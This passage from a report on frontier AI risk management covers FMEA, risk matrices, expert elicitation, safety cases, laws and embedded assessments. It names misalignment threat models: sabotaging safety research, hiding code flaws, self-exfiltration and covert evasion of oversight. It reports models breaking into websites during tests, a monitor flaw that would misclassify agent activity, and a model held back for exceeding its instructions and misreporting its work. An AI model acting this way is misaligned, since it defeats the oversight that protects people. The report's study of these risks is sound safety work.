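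Nobody knows before a training run what the model will be able to do, but Campos and colleagues argue that developers can forecast it with scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier models that predict performance from quantities such as computing power and model size. If the formula predicts that the next model will score above 60% on Cybench, the developer can start work on level 3 security at once. Campos and colleagues accept that only measurement during training can confirm the forecast.

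A forecast based on computing power alone would have missed the acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. At that rate, a developer that had scheduled its safeguards for two years ahead would have needed them after about one.

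This is a reason both to start early and to distrust the date in the plan. A developer can prepare safeguards for the fastest progress it considers plausible, because having them too early does less harm than having them too late. It can also test its models often. Campos and colleagues ask for tests at fixed intervals as well as after set increases in computing, because new tools and techniques can make a model more capable after training ends.

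### Failure mode and effects analysis

An assessor still has to put numbers on the risks. A widely used way to do this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the techniques that researchers compared with STPA. Analysts give each possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it will occur and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and deal with the highest first. The shop's analysts might produce this table:

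| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys a hostile e-mail and pays | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| It quotes another customer's address | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| It refuses a valid refund | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| It pays the same refund twice | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

A daily report of refunds, with an alarm for unusual totals, might lower the first failure's detection score from 6 to 2. The failure's priority number would then fall to 7 × 4 × 2 = 56, and the leaked address would become the most urgent problem.

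The multiplication looks more exact than it is. A score of 8 means worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure that would bankrupt the shop can score 10, 2 and 2, for a priority number of 40, and rank below a nuisance that scores 4, 5 and 3, for a priority number of 60. Multiplying also magnifies small disagreements. If one analyst scores a failure 5 on all three scales and another scores it 6, their results are 125 and 216.

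*Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) tested whether two groups of staff from the same British hospital trust would agree when analysing the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups described the process similarly, and each identified 50 failures, but only 17% of the failures were common to both. The groups also scored failures so differently that they set different priorities.

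Two groups are a small sample, and the low overlap does not show that either list was wrong. Both may have been correct but incomplete, like those of the students who searched for threats with STRIDE. The disagreement over scores is harder to dismiss, because the hospital would have spent its money differently depending on which group it asked. The shop could sensibly have two teams list failures separately and combine the lists, but it should be more cautious about relying on either team's ranking.

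### Errors in risk matrices

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, even though it only sorts them into a few broad boxes by likelihood and severity. Suppose the shop calls a likelihood high if it is above 50% a year, and a loss high if it is above £50,000. A risk is rated "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
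|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty refund fraud | 60% | £15,000 | Medium | £9,000 |
| Organised refund fraud | 40% | £35,000 | Low | £14,000 |
| Leak of the customer database | 15% | £60,000 | Medium | £9,000 |

The risk with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating. If the shop followed the matrix, it would have no chance of dealing with that risk first, compared with a one-in-three chance if it picked one of the three at random.

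Cox analysed this problem mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning common harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in the shop's table. Differences are also lost at the top of the scale, where a leak that costs £60,000 and one that costs £60 million both count as high.

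Some assessors use a matrix because they have no figures, and it can at least help them start a discussion about which risks belong near the top. Assessors who have figures lose information by sorting them into the matrix's cells, and would do better to multiply the figures and report the range of uncertainty.

### Asking experts for numbers

The most serious AI risks have no accident records from which to calculate a rate, so assessors ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest using one to find out which hacking task a model would have to master to raise the odds of a criminal group getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would make a better key risk indicator (KRI) than an ordinary benchmark, because a score on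 it would correspond to a change in real-world risk.

In a 2025 pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, experts used results from Cybench to estimate probabilities. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. The researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. They used both a Delphi study and language models acting as experts. They then combined the estimates by running many simulations with values drawn at random from the uncertain ranges.

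The ranges matter because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose each of the four factors could plausibly be half or twice the experts' middle value. If every estimate is too low by a factor of two, the true risk is 16 times the calculated one. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about four, which may still put a risk on the wrong side of the tolerance.

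Experts may also disagree so widely that the result depends on how the assessor combines their answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.3%, so a developer with a tolerance of 2% may go ahead if it reports the median but has to stop if it reports the mean. Assessors should therefore state in advance how they will combine the answers, and report all of them.

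Even when experts agree, they can be wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut them by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is still relevant because it concerned the programmers' own recent work, which should be easier to assess than the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

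METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the risk from AI that automates AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like Anthropic's. (People are calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's assessment in November supported this objection, since it found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while human researchers remained in control.

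The same assessment shows how far a survey can differ from a measurement. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Their productivity is not the same as the company's progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Anyone who had used the survey answer to estimate the company's progress would have been wrong by a factor of about six.

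### What researchers have not settled

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It distinguishes between problems on which scientists disagree, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and cases in which companies fail to apply an accepted method. This helps to identify who should act. Research might narrow the spread between experts' estimates of cyberattacks, but a company can write down its risk tolerance without new research.

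Standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes both opportunities and losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A developer that followed only ISO 31000 could treat a danger to the public as one consideration among its business goals. Ziosi and colleagues therefore give priority to Guide 51, which is about protecting people.

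Another unsettled problem is what to include. Assessors need to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but what people can do with a general-purpose model depends on their prompts, its tools and the systems they connect it to. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The uncertainty in the final figure does not cover the missing scenarios, because the assessor never estimated them. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose solutions, and they warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand too poorly to describe its difficulties.

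### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument so that critics can attack each part of it. At the top is a claim about a system in a stated use. Below it are the claims that would make it true, each with its evidence. For the refund assistant, the top claim might be that false refunds will cost the shop no more than £100 a month on average. This could rest on three claims:

- No more than 500 hostile e-mails will arrive each month. The evidence is the shop's mail records.
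- With the filter in place, no more than 0.1% of them will succeed. The evidence is a test in which 3,000 substantially different attacks all failed.
- No false refund will exceed £200. The evidence is a test showing that the payment company rejects larger ones.

Multiplying the three limits gives £100. A critic can now see that the number of e-mails is the weakest part of the estimate, because it may rise once fraudsters hear about the assistant. The shop can also decide how many e-mails would make it switch the assistant off.

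*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer might make about an advanced AI system. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls may be strong enough to prevent one, or the system may be trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The developer may also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. An argument from inability is usually the easiest to test, but it does not carry over to a more capable model. Campos and colleagues make the related point that capability tests can no longer show an absence of risk once a model has dangerous capabilities.

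### An assessment that outsiders checked

Anthropic has published several assessments of this kind and had outsiders review them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with reviews from METR and an internal team, and largely agreed with both. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but it considered several of the report's supporting claims weak.

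Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. These included Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic kept for internal use. One section is about misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues something its developer and a reasonable observer would object to. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

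Anthropic calculates the risk separately for misalignment it already knows about, for unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and for unknown misalignment that would appear only in rare ones. For each, it multiplies

chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The factors are rated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it has seen is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and that testing and experience with earlier models would probably have revealed a widespread problem. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in rare situations, where it relies partly on monitoring. It argues that a model would probably have to try several times to cause great harm, and that staff would notice at least one attempt. The argument pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic rated the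 risk "low" because of the uncertainty.

Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. This dependence can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that the models have such capabilities, and that each of three checks misses harmful behaviour 80% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they do not. The average miss rate is 13.5%, so an assessor who treated the checks as independent would expect all three to fail about 0.25% of the time. The correct figure is about 2.7%, more than ten times as high, because the checks tend to fail together.

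The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the overall rating but questions much of the argument for it, including the confidence in monitoring. Anthropic did not notice that a test had given its models unintended internet access 141,006 times, or that they had broken into real websites on three occasions, until a wider review after similar events at OpenAI. thezvi also doubts that the absence of eight listed dangers is much evidence against unlisted ones. Anthropic itself lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

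In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

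METR and Anthropic gave the same rating, but METR's reasons are much less reassuring about the future. A low rating based on good safeguards and training may hold for a somewhat more capable model, but one based on limited capability has to be reassessed for each new model, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An outside review that reported only agreement or disagreement with the rating would not have revealed this difference.

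Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic later agreed to give six people from METR roughly the same access to its offices and researchers as an employee has, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

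METR had much more access for its November work on automated research and reached a more critical conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

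Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind the November findings. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that even the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but told critics that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

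## What laws, companies and practitioners do at each stage

Anthropic voluntarily let METR examine its research, but laws in Europe and the United States now require developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to assess risks, publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Many companies have promised to do more than the laws require. Most of these rules and promises apply when a model is released or shortly before.

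### Which laws apply, and from when

| Law | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
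| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |

The EU Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing (red teaming) and assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that regulators can demand documents and interview employees, and that the EU's AI Office has hired 38 more people to enforce the rules.

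A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply. Anthropic is a signatory, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

Under the American laws, a developer instead writes its own safety framework, publishes it and must then keep to it. In California the main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise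 to test "as appropriate" than a promise to test every three months.

None of these duties falls on the shop with the refund assistant, because it rents its model. The supplier has to test the model, but these rules don't require anyone to test whether a stranger's e-mail can trigger a refund. The shop's main duty under the EU Act is probably to make sure customers know they are writing to an AI. If it also used AI to decide which customers may buy on credit, that system would count as high-risk under the Act, and the shop would have much heavier duties. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

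### What triggers a check at each stage

| Stage | Method | Who requires or promises it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Risk assessment | EU Code and California: written risk thresholds | The developer plans or trains a model large enough for the rules to apply |
| Design | Design review | EU Act, for high-risk systems only | The intended use is on the Act's list |
| Training | Capability evaluation, red teaming, risk assessment | EU Code: short evaluations. OpenAI: safety documentation | Amounts of time or computing that the developer sets in advance; each continuation of a large training run |
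| Internal deployment | Risk assessment, behavioural tests | California: a policy on extensive internal use. OpenAI: a safety review | The decision to let staff use the model |
| Release | Red teaming, risk assessment | EU Act, California and most company policies | The launch of a new model |
| Operation | Risk assessment, audit | EU Code: updated reports. Illinois: audits. All but Illinois in the table above: incident reports | Six months, a year, or a serious incident |
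| Retirement | Record-keeping | EU Act, for high-risk systems | A fixed period after the system went on the market |

Design review gets the least attention. The EU Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have procedures for "design control and design verification", but no equivalent wording covers general-purpose models. A developer could comply with every rule on frontier models without asking anyone outside the design team to read the plan.

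The rules do require some planning. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, so the developer has to describe the next level of danger before a model gets there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 policy written to meet the EU and Californian rules, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the second cyberattack tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The framework has no tiers yet for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

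The choice of baseline matters for such tiers. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from the tools of 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as rival chatbots improve. Stelling and colleagues found that several other companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company may add a little to what the others already offer, the whole industry can become more dangerous without anyone crossing a threshold.

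### Permission to train

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm outside the company before anyone outside has access to it, and some developers have since introduced stricter conditions for training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards before release for a model with a "High" capability, and during development for one with a "Critical" capability, even if the company did not plan to release it.

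In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and paused internal work on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. The threshold did have consequences, but the pause came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. It's hard to know whether a test result alone would have led to the pause.

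In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind, because a model can gain dangerous abilities partway through. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aspiration, and doubts that one for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

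The guidelines combine all three methods in one stage. According to The Indian Express, people and AI agents should check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, which is a form of design review. Red teams should attack the isolated environments where the model trains, using versions of the model saved during the run. The documentation then combines the evidence in a risk assessment.

Red teaming can show whether the isolation would hold against a very capable model only by using such a model. If the isolation fails, the test may cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis before each such test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the pretraining before it or the model's use afterwards.

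Anthropic has also delayed training. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, reports that the company postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen security and temporarily stopped some tests that gave models internet access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay would last six weeks or more, until January, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller experiments continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but six weeks may still help the people who have to secure the computers before the run starts.

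Google DeepMind's policy sets thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, nine include conditions for halting a release and eight, including Google DeepMind's, include conditions for halting development. The lack of development conditions in the other four matters more now that companies know training itself can be dangerous.

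### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises what the reviewers look at:

1. Before employees use a model for practical work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether unsafe actions would be noticed.
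2. Before the public gets it, OpenAI runs further safety tests and studies the warnings that came up while employees were using it. Outside organisations also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

The order is sensible because employees' varied, unscripted work can reveal problems that a test designer did not think of, and the company can still cancel the release when it learns of them. But employees can give the model access to the internet and company systems, so a review before internal use has to be strict. A company that treats its staff as one more group of testers will tend to give them the model too early.

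In November, OpenAI described reviews at every transition as a requirement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to less. Under the framework, assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". It covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight. It is unclear whether a company can be fined for breaking a promise made in a blog post but not in its legal framework.

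The framework does have one useful requirement for the release decision. OpenAI must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The shop's limit of 500 hostile e-mails a month is a condition of this kind.

At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Leaders with a launch date to meet can therefore overrule the people who know most about the risk, although the board can step in.

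At least one review has stopped a release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and reporting on its own work. The model persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier models did, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Because OpenAI sets the bar, outsiders cannot tell how far below it the earlier model fell.

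California's law explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Amodei has announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives testers a short time with the finished model before it is used to build the next one.

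OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use broadly similar methods before a public release. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with red teaming and expert reviews, and that Google uses automated tests and manual attacks by specialist teams. The companies' own staff still do much of this work. Anthropic and Google both promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

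### Does the EU Act cover tests before release?

The EU AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's models all happened during tests, so European regulators' power to act on them may depend on how this exemption is interpreted. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says that the AI Office sent both companies formal questions because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

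On a plain reading, a laboratory test of an unreleased model is exempt. The practical argument for the exemption is that developers have to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and lawmakers did not want to regulate every experiment like a product.

Several other passages suggest that the exemption does not cover everything before release. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This duty would achieve little if the Act did not apply before release, although a defender of the exemption could answer that the developer only has to complete the assessment by launch day.

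Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Act's preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and the use does not affect people's rights. A company whose internal model writes most of the code for its products might find the first condition hard to meet.

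European Commission guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and count the developer's later training as part of the same model. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and then trains the same model further to make it better at hacking. A regulator could argue that the model is already on the market, so testing the new version would not count as testing before release.

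The Act also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within its scope, which it defines as a planned trial that gathers data outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape to the internet does not fit that definition well.

The exemption therefore looks strongest for a new model that has never left the laboratory or been used for practical work, and weakest for a further-trained version of a product already on sale. Reporting duties are just as uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but thinks future ones may not be. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those investigations may produce a clearer answer.

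### How often companies promise to test again

An evaluation goes out of date when a model gets more training or new tools. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve companies' policies specified when or how often to evaluate. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA were the exceptions.

Even a definite schedule can be too slow. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR reviewed and Anthropic has since replaced, called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of further improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training method. If it grows tenfold a year, it takes about seven months to quadruple, so the six-month rule applies first. If growth becomes twice as fast, quadrupling takes under four months, and a company that tested only every six months would test too late.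 A policy needs both triggers, as well as one for new tools.

The EU Code similarly says that signatories should run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or computing, or when more people get access. For their most capable models, they must also reconsider at least every six months whether their report to the AI Office needs updating. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has accepted this duty and will formally assess its own framework at least once a year. Reconsidering a report is less demanding than testing the model again, since a manager can do it by reading the old results.

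### A rating of twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. For each criterion at each company, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

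| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting existing practices. The potential gain is largest in governance, where companies can copy arrangements from banks. The attainable score is lowest in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well for AI.

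Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They test for dangers on a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for finding others. Open-ended red teaming would help most here. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments from one version to the next. Without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, a reader cannot tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards.

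The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. Campos and Papadatos helped write both the framework and the rating, so a low score means that a company's policy differs from what SaferAI recommends. Another group might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

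METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies it compared, while the median governance score in SaferAI's rating was 20%. These results are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy covered accountability, while SaferAI checked for specific arrangements, such as an executive responsible for risk. All twelve companies would satisfy a regulator who asked only whether they had a policy on accountability.

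### Assessors inside the company

A company with a well-written policy may not follow it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site.

Most outside testers access a model through an online connection, so they can attack it but cannot see which permissions the company's own agents have or whether anyone reads the warnings. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They also say that serious concerns the company leaves unresolved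 should go to its board or another oversight body and, if that fails, to a government agency.

METR ran the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. One was that changing a single setting would have caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and a reviewer who read only the policy could not have found it.

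Charnock and colleagues discuss three main objections:

| Objection | Possible remedy | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors could leak trade secrets, some of which they may overhear by accident | Company computers, escorts, a separate office, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor | Escorts and restricted areas make it harder to notice something unexpected |
| They could find embarrassing or illegal conduct, and a court could demand their notes | Agreed rules on publication and redaction, and a chance for the company to respond | Readers see less of the evidence |
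| The work takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and the few qualified evaluators | Standard contracts, a dedicated contact person, shorter visits | Shorter visits are less thorough |

The worry about courts is realistic, since a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company that invites assessors takes on legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will mostly have to accept these risks, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

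An optional exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish, could undermine the scheme. If companies withdraw from the assessments that go badly, the published ones will make the industry look better than it is. A contract with such a clause should at least let the assessors announce that the company withdrew.

According to the proposal, the benefits should substantially outweigh the burden, but it gives no estimate of either. This is most plausible for companies that have already had an expensive accident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident led to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of evaluators may be a more serious limit than cost, because an expert who spends four months in one company's office cannot test another company's model before release.

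### What OpenAI's assessors are allowed to see

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

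Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The terms are narrower than those Charnock and colleagues recommend:

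| | Proposal | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Staff | Access comparable to that of employees doing similar work | Approved employees; assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Internal messages | A possible source of information | No access to the company's Slack channels |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Two reports from Apollo; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
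| Redaction | Sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

Another restriction concerns what employees say. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder to report what only employees know, and access to that knowledge is one of the main reasons for placing assessors inside the company.

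In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to conduct them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed for an alleged breach of trust, which Korbak disputes, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

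The critics are right that the assessors don't have the same access as an employee. The pilot is still worthwhile, because they can examine unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely see. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which may be the pilot's most important omission.

### Written promises and evidence of practice

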